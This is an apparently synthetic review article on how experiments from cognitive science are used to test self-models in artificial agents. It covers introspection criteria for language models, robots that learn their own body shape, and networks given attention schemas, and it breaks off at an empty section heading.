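# Using Experiments from Cognitive Science to Test Self-Models in Artificial Agents

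## What a self-model is and what a test of one must show

A self-model is an agent's representation of itself. It may cover the agent's body, attention, knowledge, dispositions or current internal states. People have several, including a sense of where their limbs are and a sense of whether they know a name they can't recall. Psychologists and animal researchers have spent decades testing how accurate self-models are and where they fail. Since about 2022, computer scientists have applied many of these tests to robots, small neural networks and large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents.

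A four-legged robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006 is a simple example of a self-model in a machine. In *Empirical perspectives from the self-model theory of subjectivity*, Metzinger (2008) describes how the robot moves its joints, infers its own shape by comparing the movements with its sensor readings, and uses this model to plan a way of walking. When part of a leg is missing, the robot revises the model and learns to limp. The model is about the robot, it can be right or wrong, and it guides what the robot does.

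Suppose that a language model, when asked about an obscure person, computes a signal for whether it holds any facts about that name, and declines to answer when the signal is low. That signal concerns the model's own knowledge. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, Lindsey (2026) notes that researchers have found circuits that separate known from unknown names.

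Neither example requires the agent to describe itself in words. A self-report is anything an agent outputs about its own states, traits or reasons. An agent can have a self-model without making self-reports, as the robot does. A language model can also produce fluent self-reports that are not based on a self-model, because it has learned from a lot of text in which people describe their own minds. Psychologists use the term "confabulation" for a sincere-sounding account of one's own states or reasons that does not derive from them.

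A self-model should be distinguished from metacognition, which is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. For example, a student uses metacognition when she senses that she hasn't understood a chapter and rereads it. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) found no agreed definition of the term for language models. Some researchers apply it to any revision of a draft answer, while others apply it only to judgments of competence that draw on internal representations. This disagreement may be one reason the studies in the survey reach opposite conclusions about whether models have metacognition.

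Introspection is narrower than self-modeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) gives three minimal conditions: the process must yield judgments about mental states, only about one's own, and only about those that are current or just past. Many philosophers add that it must be fairly direct, detect a state that already existed, or take some effort. The robot's knowledge of its legs therefore does not count as introspection, and neither does a person's knowledge of their own character. Both still involve self-models, and researchers can test both.

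### Theories of self-knowledge and the errors they predict

Several theories of self-knowledge began as theories of consciousness. Each also implies something about when self-reports will be right or wrong, which researchers can test without settling anything about consciousness.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that there are no selves, only organisms that run a model of themselves and cannot recognize it as a model. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Being No One*, Metzinger (2005) calls this property of the model transparency. Attention cannot reach the earlier stages of processing that build the model, so a person takes its content as fact. Metzinger calls the resulting structural limit on what a system can learn about itself autoepistemic closure.

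On this theory, a report follows the content of the self-model. The report is right as long as incoming evidence keeps the model matched to the body, but when the evidence misleads, the person sincerely reports something false. Metzinger illustrates this with a patient of the neuropsychologist Vilayanur Ramachandran who had a paralyzed phantom arm. Ramachandran placed a mirror so that the reflection of the healthy arm appeared where the missing one would be. When the patient moved his healthy hand, he felt the phantom move, and when he closed his eyes, it froze again. In the rubber-hand illusion, an experimenter strokes a visible rubber hand and the subject's hidden real hand in time with each other. Subjects come to feel the strokes in the rubber hand, and when they point to the hidden hand, their reach shifts toward the rubber one. Any theory with an internal body model would predict these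 results, so they do not favor Metzinger's over the others. They do show that an experimenter can test for such a model by changing the evidence while leaving the body as it is, and checking whether the report changes.

*The attention schema theory* (Graziano and Webb, 2015) extends the idea from the body to attention, the competition of signals for the brain's limited processing. It proposes that the brain controls attention better with a simplified model of it, the attention schema, and that this model leads people to conclude that they have subjective experience. Because no internal model is perfect, reports of awareness should usually, but not always, match what the brain is attending to. They should also leave out the underlying mechanism. *We Are Machines That Claim to Be Conscious* (Graziano, 2019) argues that a machine that consults only its internal data cannot determine that its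 claims rest on computation. Researchers have since built attention schemas into artificial networks.

Older accounts deal with the step from having a state to judging that one has it. They distinguish two kinds of representation. A first-order representation is about the task or the world, such as a percept of a red tomato. A second-order representation is about another of the agent's representations, such as the judgment "I am seeing red".

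Inner-sense accounts, which go back to John Locke, treat introspection as something like perception directed inward. The philosopher David Armstrong called it a "self-scanning process in the brain". Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich proposed a simple version in 2003. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a monitoring mechanism copies the content of a belief, adds "I believe that" to the front, and stores the result as a new belief. On this view, the state exists before the report and causes it. The report is correct whenever the mechanism works, and people need no evidence from their own behavior to make it.

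Errors should then come from malfunction, and a malfunction could leave a person's understanding of other people intact. Nichols and Stich argued that the evidence fits. They wrote that autistic people do poorly on tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs yet describe their own mental states well, while people with schizophrenia reason well about minds in general but lose track of their own thoughts and actions. Researchers still dispute that evidence. The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that copying the content of a state does not reveal whether the state is a belief or a desire, because that difference lies in its causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* adds the objection that an inner sense should sometimes misfire, so that somebody sees red but judges that it seems orange, and nobody appears ever to have met such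 a case.

Higher-order thought theory, whose main proponent is David Rosenthal, replaces the inner sense with a thought. A mental state is conscious when the person has a thought, usually itself unconscious, about being in that state. A sincere report expresses this thought, so the report is wrong when the thought misdescribes the state. Rosenthal accepts that the thought can even occur without the state, so that a person has a conscious experience of red without a first-order perception of red. The reverse happens in blindsight. People with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and seem blind in part of the visual field, but when experimenters ask them to guess what is there, they guess with remarkable accuracy. On a higher-order account, they have the first-order representation but lack the second-order one. Blindsight suggests that a machine's good performance on a task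 is no evidence that it represents its own processing.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people learn their own beliefs and decisions by turning on themselves the faculty they use to read other minds, and that they have no inner monitor for these states. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers, 2009) compares four accounts of how self-knowledge relates to knowledge of other minds and defends this one, which Carruthers (2011) calls the Interpretive Sensory-Access theory. On this theory, the faculty receives only sensory material. In one's own case that includes inner speech and mental images, which nobody else can observe, but never the belief or decision itself. People must therefore infer what they think from cues, and their self-reports should be wrong where an onlooker with the same cues would be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) had reached a similar view about how people explain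 their choices.

Carruthers illustrates the theory with experiments in which students write an essay in favor of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. Some believe they chose freely to write it, and others believe they had little choice. Afterwards, only the free-choice group reports weaker opposition to the fees, although both groups' arguments are typically equally good. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, the students rate it as unimportant, contradicting their answers from a few weeks earlier, and then report their opposition unchanged. Carruthers argues that the students feel bad about having freely argued for something harmful, and give the first answer that relieves the feeling. If they had direct access to their real opinion, they would notice that they were lying, which ought to make them feel worse.

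Defenders of an inner monitor reply that people sometimes interpret themselves and sometimes have direct access to their thoughts. Carruthers answers that these defenders need a principled account of when each method applies, and that many of the errors concern ordinary thoughts to which people should have been paying attention. A philosopher who commented on Carruthers's summary objected that hearing oneself say inwardly that fees should not rise is evidence of a belief only if one knows that one's inner speech usually matches one's beliefs. The philosopher found it hard to see how anyone could learn this without some direct access, and added that the essay experiments show that self-knowledge is fallible but do not show that it is as fallible as knowledge of other people.

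An experiment can address fallibility by comparing an agent's reports about itself with the judgments of a well-informed observer. This comparison tests for privileged access, meaning access to facts about oneself that are unavailable to an observer who sees only the inputs and outputs. An inner monitor would provide such access, but self-interpretation provides it only to the extent that the interpreter has private cues. A language model that interpreted itself using only its visible text would have no advantage over any other competent reader of that text.

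### How a language model computes an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each input token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention (different from human attention) brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second operation transforms the result. The layer adds its output to the vector it received, so each position in the text has a running total across the layers, which researchers call the residual stream. The numbers the network computes are its activations. They change with every input, whereas the weights, which determine how each layer transforms what it receives, stay fixed after training.

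After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero the software always picks the most probable token, and higher settings make the choice more random.

Information about the model's internal state can reach a self-report in two ways. It can travel inside the network, since activations in lower layers and at earlier positions feed into later computations. It can also travel through the text, because every token the model outputs becomes part of its next input. A person reading the conversation sees only the text. Much of the difficulty in experiments on language models is finding out which way the information went.

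Unlike psychologists, researchers who study artificial agents can record every activation. They can train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, and they can change the activations while the model is answering, for example by adding a vector that represents a concept.

Training has two main stages. The first produces a base model, which continues a text the way such texts usually continue. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant and teaches it what to answer when users ask about its name, its maker or its nature. Both stages supply material for self-reports that don't depend on the model's current activations. Post-training can also suppress self-reports. Lindsey found that some older Claude models tended to decline introspective exercises, while variants trained not to refuse did better. A model's denial that it has inner states is therefore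 no better evidence than a claim to have them.

### Four questions about a self-report

When asked what it is, a language model may well answer "I am a transformer" (the network design described in the preceding paragraphs). This answer tells a researcher very little about the model's self-knowledge, even though it is correct for nearly all current language models.

Lindsey proposes four criteria that a model's description of its internal state must meet to show what he calls introspective awareness: accuracy, grounding, internality and metacognitive representation. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026), a critique of introspection experiments, sets two conditions, privileged access and second-order computation. The two lists overlap, and together they give four questions to ask about any self-report.

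**Is the report accurate?** Checking this requires ground truth, an independent measurement of the fact being reported. When a transformer model reports "I am a transformer", the report is accurate. Many other self-reports are not. Models claim knowledge they lack, deny knowledge they have, and misdescribe how their networks do calculations. For some purposes, only accuracy matters. A user deciding how far to trust an answer needs the model's stated confidence to be right, however the model arrived at it.

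A test must show that the report depends causally on the state it describes, so that if the state had been different, the description would have been different too. Lindsey calls this grounding. "I am a transformer" fails this criterion because the model learned the sentence in training. A network of some other design trained on the same text would presumably give the same answer, which would be false.

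Grounding is hard to establish by observation alone. A model might express less confidence on questions where it makes more errors only because hard questions tend to contain rare words. Its confidence would then track its errors without depending on anything in the network that concerns whether the answer is right. Experimenters can address this problem by changing the internal state while holding the question fixed, then checking whether the report changes too. Lindsey's experiments do this by adding concept vectors to the activations, and models sometimes report the addition.

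**Could an observer have given the same report from the inputs and outputs?** Lindsey's internality criterion excludes reports that a model could infer from its own earlier output. For instance, a model may detect that a user has tricked it out of its safety training because its last few replies look odd, but anyone reading those replies could detect the same thing. The privileged-access condition of Singh and colleagues addresses the input, requiring that a report depend on internal states beyond what the input provides. The report "I am a transformer" also fails on this count, since anyone with a little knowledge of the field would say the same about a current language model without examining it.

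To test for privileged access, researchers give the public information to an observer, such as a second model or a simple classifier, and compare its accuracy with the model's own. Singh and colleagues applied this check to an earlier experiment in which models predicted labels derived from their own activations, and found that classifiers given only the input did as well as the models. A weak observer makes almost any self-report look privileged. Singh and colleagues cite a stricter standard from Song and colleagues (2025), which requires a self-report to be more reliable than anything a third party could obtain with the same amount of computation or less.

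**Does the report come from a second-order representation?** Lindsey imagines an experimenter who asks a model what it is thinking about while stimulating the neurons that push it toward the word "love". The model answers "I am thinking about love". This report is accurate, it depends on the stimulated state, and no one could have predicted it from the text alone. But the model may have begun with "I am thinking about" because the question invites that phrasing, and then produced the word that the stimulation made most likely. It could have done this without representing the fact that it had a thought about love.

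Lindsey instead asks the model whether it notices any unexpected thought. The push toward "love" does not by itself produce a "yes", so a correct "yes" seems to need a further step in which the network registers something about its own state. He regards this as indirect evidence that the network represents its own state, and grants that he has not demonstrated this directly.

Singh and colleagues think that a very simple mechanism can achieve the further step. For example, a rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of the activations exceeds a threshold. It would detect interventions reliably and pass the yes-or-no test, but it would not monitor the state as a state of its own. They also point out that everything a language model does draws on its activations. When a model classifies a film review as positive, it uses its internal representation of sentiment,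 but people don't normally call that introspection. They are looking for something like a reflective computer program, which can obtain descriptions of the values in its memory and act on those descriptions, whereas an ordinary program only uses the values. They think that finding this in a network requires experiments in which first-order and second-order accounts predict different behavior, and eventually evidence about the network's internal organization.

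"I am a transformer" is not a second-order statement, even though the model is its subject, because a network's design is not one of the network's representations. The model can retrieve this fact in the same way that it retrieves the capital of France.

Lindsey and his critics disagree partly about which theory of introspection should set the standard. Lindsey defines introspective awareness by what a model can do, and allows that the mechanism may be shallow. Singh and colleagues challenge the stronger claim that a model has a dedicated capacity to inspect its own states, as inner-sense and higher-order theories describe. They acknowledge that other accounts require less. On one such account, a person answers "Do you believe that Stanford is south of Berkeley?" by thinking about the geography of California, without looking inward. A language model could do the same, and its report would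 be accurate and depend on what it had learned.

Privileged access and second-order representation can also occur separately. A model that predicts its own answer to a question by starting to compute it uses information an observer lacks, but it need not represent any of its states as states. A self-interpreter of the kind Carruthers describes forms second-order representations when it makes judgments about its own beliefs, but it bases those judgments on cues that an observer could largely share. If Carruthers is right about people, many sincere human reports of belief would do poorly on a strict test of privileged access, and failing the same test would not in itself make a language model different from us.

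## Robots that learn a model of their own body

A robot's model of its own body is the easiest self-model to start testing, because an experimenter can check it with a ruler. If the robot's hand is 30 centimeters from the base in the model but 32 when measured, the model is off by 2 centimeters.

In people, the corresponding self-model is the body schema, a largely unconscious representation of the body's shape, how its parts can move, and how a movement will change what they feel and see. People rely on it when they touch an earlobe without looking. *Body models in humans, animals, and robots* (Hoffmann, 2020) distinguishes long-term knowledge of the body, such as the length of a forearm, from the constantly updated estimate of its current posture.

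The rubber-hand illusion, in which people come to feel touches in a fake hand, shows how quickly that estimate can go wrong. Botvinick and Cohen described it in 1998. Experimenters ask subjects to point to their hidden hand and to fill in a questionnaire about what they feel. *Drifting perceptual patterns suggest prediction errors fusion rather than hypothesis selection* (Hinz, Lanillos and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier studies in which the illusion began after 11 to 23 seconds. The pointing error grows fastest in the first minute and keeps growing for another four minutes.

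Hinz and colleagues tested 20 volunteers with the rubber hand 15 to 40 centimeters from the real one. At distances up to 25 centimeters, the volunteers judged their real hand to be about 14 millimeters closer to the rubber hand than it was. At longer distances the shift was smaller and not statistically different from zero. Questionnaire scores showed some illusion at every distance and did not correlate with the shift. The missing correlation is weak evidence by itself because the sample was small and the pointing imprecise, but it agrees with other work suggesting that the felt illusion and the shift come from different processes. If so, a person's report about their body may be a poor guide to the body model that controls their movements.

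### A four-legged robot that infers its own shape

The walking robot that Bongard and colleagues built in 2006 started out without information about how its parts fitted together. It had eight motorized joints and sensors for the tilt of its body. It worked out its shape in a cycle:

1. The robot makes a random movement and records how its body tilts.
2. Its software generates 15 candidate bodies in a physics simulator and adjusts them until their simulated tilt resembles the recorded tilt.
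3. The software searches for a movement on which the candidates disagree most about the resulting tilt.
4. The robot performs that movement, and the software revises the candidates to fit the new data as well.

The third step matters because several body models can fit the results of the same few movements equally well. Only a movement for which they predict different results can rule some of them out. After 16 movements, the software takes the best model, simulates ways of walking with it, and sends the most promising one to the real robot.

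Over 30 runs, the robot found the correct arrangement of its parts 13 times. Two versions that chose their movements at random, with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computation, found it 7 and 8 times. Choosing informative movements therefore helped, but the robot still got its shape wrong in most runs. It could not check its models against its real shape, but it could compute how much they disagreed with each other, and this disagreement correlated moderately with their actual error (rank correlation of 0.425). The disagreement is therefore a crude signal of confidence about the robot's models rather than about its body.

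The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The software repeated the cycle, starting from the best earlier model and this time changing only the sizes of the limbs. The damaged leg was 9.7 centimeters long, and the software's estimates were off by an average of 2.2 centimeters. The versions with random movements were off by 4.6 and 5.6 centimeters.

Hoffmann points out that the robot did this inside an engineered simulator that already contained copies of its limbs, motors, sensors and environment. The robot learned how these parts were arranged, which is much less than discovering from scratch that it had a body.

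### Self-models learned from cameras

Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, replaced the simulated body with a neural network. They moved a robot arm at random and recorded its joint angles in 7,888 poses, using five depth cameras to capture its shape in each. The network takes a point in space and a set of joint angles, and outputs the distance from that point to the surface of the arm. The distance is zero on the surface, and its sign shows whether the point is inside or outside the arm. Planning software can query many points to determine what space the arm would fill in a pose it has never taken. The predictions were accurate to about one percent of the workspace. In a simulated test, the software planned 95 paths that the model predicted would avoid an obstacle, and 92 of them did.

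The researchers then unplugged a motor, which froze one joint at 90 degrees. In a separate test, they lengthened the arm with a plastic stick. Both changes produced a large gap between the predicted and observed shapes. To find the cause, the software searched for the joint angles that would best explain the observed shape if the old model were still correct. With the motor unplugged, the inferred angle for that joint was about 90 degrees regardless of the command. With the stick attached, the inferred angles matched the commands, so the arm itself must have changed shape. Retraining on about 50 new examples took eight minutes and corrected the model. The method assumes that only one of these two kinds of change has happened.

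In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023) trained a network to model a robot arm's body using video from one ordinary camera. The network learns by predicting the arm's silhouette and comparing it with the silhouette in the video. When they replaced a link of the arm with a bent one, the predicted silhouette no longer matched the video. They retrained the network on sets of 10 to 10,000 new images, and its error fell. They could check the model's accuracy only against two-dimensional images, because they had no direct measurement of the arm's three-dimensional shape.

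In these studies the cameras were not mounted on the robot. Hu, Chen and Lipson (2022), in *Egocentric Visual Self-Modeling for Autonomous Robot Dynamics Prediction and Adaptation*, put the camera on a legged robot and trained a network to predict how each command would move its body. When the researchers fitted the robot with a broken leg, it veered to the right and its motion no longer matched the predictions. The robot moved at random for about 30 minutes to collect new data, and after retraining it could walk forward again.

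The single-camera arm was easier to pick out in an image than a robot outside a laboratory would be. It was black and blue and stood against a plain background, so a simple color rule could separate it from everything else. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra, 2025) repeated the method with leaves, pigeons or laboratory equipment in the background and measured how well the extracted silhouette overlapped the real one, where 1 is a perfect match. The color rule scored between 0.15 and 0.25, while a network trained to recognize the robot scored between 0.67 and 0.71.

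Blur and other image noise also raised the self-model's error three- to fivefold. Going by the reported figures, that would make it worse than retrieving the stored image with the most similar joint angles. Filtering out the noise brought the error back nearly to its original level. The added error therefore came mostly from the images that reached the self-model, and the original system had depended on its designers to show it which pixels were the robot.

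### Prediction error, change detection and repair

Three measures from these experiments also apply to other agents. The most basic is prediction error, the difference between a self-model's prediction about the agent and an independent measurement. The predicted quantity may be the position of a robot's hand or the answer a language model will give to a question.

The choice of measurement matters because a self-model can be internally consistent and fit much of the evidence, yet still misplace the body. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) compares two models of a simulated arm that differ only in where they place the joint axes. The two models produced images of nearly equal quality, but one misplaced the hand by 34.2 millimeters on average and the other by 2.5. Changing the background from white to black reversed which model had the better image score. The models' own predictions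 did not reveal the problem either. For a given target, the software could find joint angles that, according to either model, brought the hand to within about 0.03 millimeters. When the arm moved to those angles, it missed by 2.3 millimeters with one model and 7.6 with the other.

Change detection tests whether an agent registers a change in itself. The experimenter makes the change, so the right answer is known. Researchers do something similar when they alter a language model's activations and ask whether it detects the change. The robots detect damage through a rise in prediction error, but a noisy camera can also raise that error. A good test therefore also needs trials in which only the agent's surroundings or sensors change, to reveal false alarms.

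Repair measures how much new evidence and time an agent needs to correct its self-model after a change. Recovering a skill is not enough to show repair. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) explains that some robots respond to damage by searching directly for movements that work, without first modeling their own bodies. A robot that manages to limp after damage may have found its gait this way. The experiment with the shortened leg is more informative because the researchers could compare the leg length in the revised model with the leg's actual length.

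### Does the robot model itself or just an object?

A skeptic could say that these robots model an object that happens to be themselves. The same software could learn a model of a crane from the crane's joint angles and a video of it. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that earlier visual self-models assume the robot already knows which body in the camera's view is its own. Robot versions of the rubber-hand and mirror tests address this objection, with mixed success.

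Hinz and colleagues gave the rubber-hand illusion to a robot arm with a camera and touch-sensitive skin. They covered the arm and touched it in time with a visible fake arm. The software estimated the joint angles, x, by repeatedly adjusting them according to this rule:

change in x = Σ [(sᵢ − gᵢ(x)) / σᵢ] · gᵢ′(x) − (x − μ) / σₓ

Here sᵢ is the reading from one of the senses, gᵢ(x) is the reading the software predicts for joint angles x, and gᵢ′(x) is the rate at which that prediction changes with the joint angles. Dividing by the variance σᵢ gives noisy senses less weight, and the last term pulls the estimate toward a prior value, μ. When the robot sees a touch on the fake arm and senses a touch on its real arm at the same time, the rule uses the fake arm's position as evidence about the real arm's position, so the estimate shifts toward the fake arm.

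As in the volunteers, the shift appeared when the arms were close together and faded with distance. But the researchers had used the human data to tune the settings for distance, so this resemblance is weak evidence that people's brains follow the same rule. *Brain-inspired bodily self-perception model for robot rubber hand illusion* (2023) reports six more versions of the experiment, on an iCub humanoid and in simulation, that reproduced behavioral and neural data from monkeys.

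The robot's estimate depends on data from touch and joint sensors, which an onlooker with only the video lacks. This partly answers the skeptic, but engineers could fit the same sensors to a crane and apply the same rule. The illusion also does not show that the robot has an especially good self-model. Hoffmann notes that conventional robot models would not easily produce such illusions because they strictly limit what the body can be like.

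In the mirror test, which Gallup introduced with chimpanzees in 1970, an experimenter secretly marks an animal's face and watches whether the animal touches the mark after looking in a mirror. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) describes a version for Nao humanoids, which learn what their faces look like and then detect the mark as something new. Other robots have identified themselves by matching their own motor activity to the movement they see. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) reports that the researchers who did that work suggested the mirror test may measure only how well an agent adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

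*MirrorBench* (2026), which adapts the mirror test to language models that process images, says that robot versions usually simplify the test. *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* (2026) reports that a simple mirror makes the policies that control robots fail.

The most direct answer to the skeptic comes from an experiment without a mirror. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave a humanoid's software its joint angles, the direction it faced, and two silhouettes from a camera, without indicating which silhouette was the robot's own. The software learned to tell them apart because the robot's current posture should match one of the silhouettes in the current image, but probably none in an image from another moment. It then identified the robot's silhouette 99.7 percent of the time when the other figure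 was a person, and 99.5 percent of the time in simulation when the other figure was an identical robot. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced, received the same scenes and joint angles and scored between 43 and 63 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The robot used the silhouettes it had chosen to learn a three-dimensional model of its body. To test how much this depended on correct choices, the researchers swapped some of the silhouettes. When every choice was correct, the predicted body overlapped the real one by 0.90 out of 1. The overlap fell to 0.72 when 70 percent were correct and to 0.11 when half were correct. As the errors increased, the model began to include the other figure's body as part of the robot's own.

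This robot does not need its designers to point out its body. However, one of the two silhouettes was always its own, so it never had to conclude that neither was. The skeptic can still reply that the robot would presumably identify the other robot as itself if engineers fed it the other robot's joint angles. But the rubber-hand illusion suggests that people also identify their bodies partly by matching what they see with what they feel, and that they make mistakes when an experimenter arranges a false match.

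## Neural networks given a model of their own attention

An experimenter can record an artificial network's attention exactly, unlike a person's, and compare it with the network's representation of it. Several groups have built small networks that have a model of their own attention, mostly to test the attention schema theory of the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano.

### What the theory claims

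In this theory, the attention schema both helps the brain control its attention and supplies the basis for what people say about their awareness.

Suppose a man looks at an apple on a crowded table. He attends to the apple in the sense that its signals outcompete those from the plates and cups, so his brain processes it deeply. His brain may also have a model of attention, which represents that it is attending to the apple. Graziano and Webb argue that if he then says "I am aware of the apple", he bases that report on the model.

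The model omits neurons and competing signals, much as a person's sense of their arm omits the tendons. The man can find in it only something that moves around and takes hold of objects without a physical mechanism, so he describes his awareness that way. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, call awareness a caricature of attention. They prefer this word to "illusion" because a caricature depicts something real.

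A system can have attention without modeling it, and can model its attention without making reports. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a framework for assessing consciousness in AI, notes that language models arguably already have an attention mechanism, but that attention schema theory also requires a descriptive model of that mechanism.

The argument that a brain would need such a model comes from control engineering, where a controller works better if it contains a model of the thing it controls. If the model also produces awareness, people should have trouble controlling their attention to things they are unaware of. Thorat and Chopra (2026), in *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness*, consider a 2006 experiment by Tsushima and colleagues among the best evidence for this link. Volunteers looked for digits in a stream of letters while dots moved in the background.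 When 5 percent of the dots moved together, too few for the volunteers to tell the direction, their performance dropped sharply. At 20 percent, the much stronger motion no longer measurably distracted them. They apparently suppressed the distraction only when they could perceive it. Thorat and Chopra caution that a stronger signal might separately cause both awareness and suppression.

### Tracking a ball with and without a schema

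Wilterson and Graziano tested whether a model of attention helps a network control its attention. Their agent had to use a paddle to catch a ball that fell along a bent path from the top of a 10-by-10-pixel grid. Random noise turned each pixel on half the time, except inside a movable 3-by-3-pixel window, the agent's "spotlight" of attention. A second grid, the attention schema, showed only where the spotlight was.

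The agent was a network with three layers of 200 units. It learned through deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates how much reward each possible move will bring. On each of the ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the spotlight contained the ball and lost half a point if it didn't, so the best possible tracking score was 5. After 150,000 training games, agents with a schema scored about 3.5, while agents trained without one scored about 0.4. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers trained an agent with the schema and switched the schema off only for the test.

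The researchers removed the schema by blanking the second grid but leaving it connected. Both versions therefore had the same number of inputs and units, so the difference in scores cannot come from network size.

One possible objection is that the agents without a schema may have lacked the information they needed. Wilterson and Graziano point out in reply that the main grid also reveals the spotlight's position, because the spotlight is the only patch without noise. But a clear patch is hard to find when half the surrounding pixels are blank as well. The agent's memory also held only what it had seen, not its own moves, so it couldn't use those moves to estimate where the spotlight had gone. The experiment therefore shows that a small network learns to steer its attention much more easily when its input includes where its attention is. Wilterson and Graziano accept that a larger network,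 or one with more training, might learn to do so without this help.

### When an agent makes its own schema

The agent in that experiment did not have to build the descriptive part of its schema. In *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024) changed the game to test whether an agent would build this part itself. Their second grid contained a black square that the agent could move independently of the spotlight. The agent earned nothing for matching the square to the spotlight. It had no memory of earlier steps and chose its moves with a four-layer network of 1,000 units per layer.

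The trained agent scored 3.74 out of 4 for tracking the ball. When the researchers made the square move at random, the score fell to 0.93. The network was the same size in both tests, so the agent must have relied on how it moved the square. An agent trained without the second grid scored −0.39, though its training had not converged.

The researchers then trained a separate network to identify which of 64 positions the spotlight was in, using different parts of the agent's input. The network was right 60 percent of the time from the main grid alone, 61 percent from the square alone, and 81 percent from both. The square therefore carried information about attention that was hard to get from the main grid.

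Some of this information came from the design of the game. The square was the same size as the spotlight, started in the same place and, like the spotlight, moved down one row at every step. Even when the square moved at random from side to side, the separate network could infer the spotlight's position from it 40 percent of the time. The agent's learning raised this to 61 percent. The agent may also have used the square as a notepad to make up for its lack of memory. Piefke and colleagues suggest that a memory or a larger network might make a schema less useful, and they plan to try the experiment with a less structured resource.

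The schema helped most at intermediate levels of noise, where the spotlight's position was hard to tell from the main grid. With no noise, or with noise in every pixel outside the spotlight, the agent did nearly as well when the square moved at random.

### Modeling the attention of others

Graziano's theory also proposes that people use the same machinery to model their own attention and other people's. If so, an agent with an attention schema should cooperate better. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents learn by trial and error from rewards. In one game, a team had to avoid randomly moving ghosts. In another, two agents cleaned a maze together.

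The researchers compared five designs that used a transformer-style attention module. One had attention alone. The other four added a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next. In three of these, the recurrent network ran before, after, or alongside attention. In the fourth, which was based on the theory, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and also produced a mask that switched individual attention scores on or off.

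This last design earned the most reward in both games. The ghost game results cover 10 training runs with different random starting points. Liu and colleagues call the results preliminary and the advantage marginal, and they show its size only in graphs. Four of the designs used the same kind of recurrent network, so that component alone cannot explain the advantage. But the mask required additional layers, so the comparison does not fully control for capacity. The researchers also left open whether the agents represented each other's attention.

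Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this more directly. They trained image classifiers to distinguish, for example, golf balls from garbage trucks. Each classifier used a transformer with six attention heads, which are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel. Some classifiers also had a schema adapted from Liu and colleagues, and predicting their own attention made up 5 percent of their training objective. The researchers recorded the classifiers' attention scores and scrambled half of the recordings. They then froze most of each network and trained the rest to tell another network's real attention scores from scrambled ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

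When both networks had a schema, the judging network was right 80.9 percent of the time. It was right 70.6 percent of the time when only the observed network had one, 54.6 percent when only the judging network had one, and 52.8 percent when neither did. A schema therefore helped a network read another network's attention a little, but it helped much more by making the network's own attention easier to read.

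The mask might explain much of this larger effect. In networks with a schema, the researchers recorded the attention scores after the mask had set some of them to zero. These zeros may make the pattern easier to tell from a scrambled one, even if the network cannot predict its own attention. The experiment did not include a network with the mask but without the training in self-prediction, which would have separated the two explanations.

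To check whether the schema helped only by making the networks more complex, Farrell and colleagues retrained them on a second image task instead of the attention task. The schema made no significant difference. This is evidence against a general benefit from added complexity, but the test had only about an 11 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size observed.

Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks color an image together. On each turn, each network chose pixels without seeing the other's current choice, and the two shared a reward that rose with newly colored pixels and fell when their choices overlapped. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04 on average, mixed pairs 1.91, and pairs without a schema 1.76. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to color more and more pixels, while its partner colored few. Farrell and colleagues infer that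 the partner with the schema had become easier to predict.

### Does self-prediction simplify the network?

Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, offer a simple explanation for why such a network might become predictable. They trained networks to classify images or film reviews while predicting some of their own activations. Training minimized this quantity:

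L = w_c · L_c + (w_s / n) · Σ(âᵢ − aᵢ)²

L_c is the classification error, aᵢ is one of the n activations, and âᵢ is the network's prediction of it. The weights w_c and w_s set how much each task counts. Training can change both the predictions and the activations, so a network can reduce the last term by predicting its activations more accurately or by making them easier to predict.

The networks did become simpler. More of the connection weights in the final layer were close to zero, and an estimate of the network's effective number of parameters fell. On the handwritten-digit task, a larger w_s generally strengthened the effect. Accuracy on that task did not improve, and the smallest networks failed to learn it when self-prediction was weighted too heavily.

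A rival explanation for the benefits in cooperative games is that self-prediction makes each agent's behavior more regular. The schema might therefore help a team even if the agents never use it to direct their attention or to understand each other. This regularity also makes it harder to measure how accurate a self-model is. A network whose activations never changed could predict them perfectly, but it would have almost nothing to know about itself. Researchers therefore need to compare a network's self-predictions with those of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average activation.

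### Work since 2025

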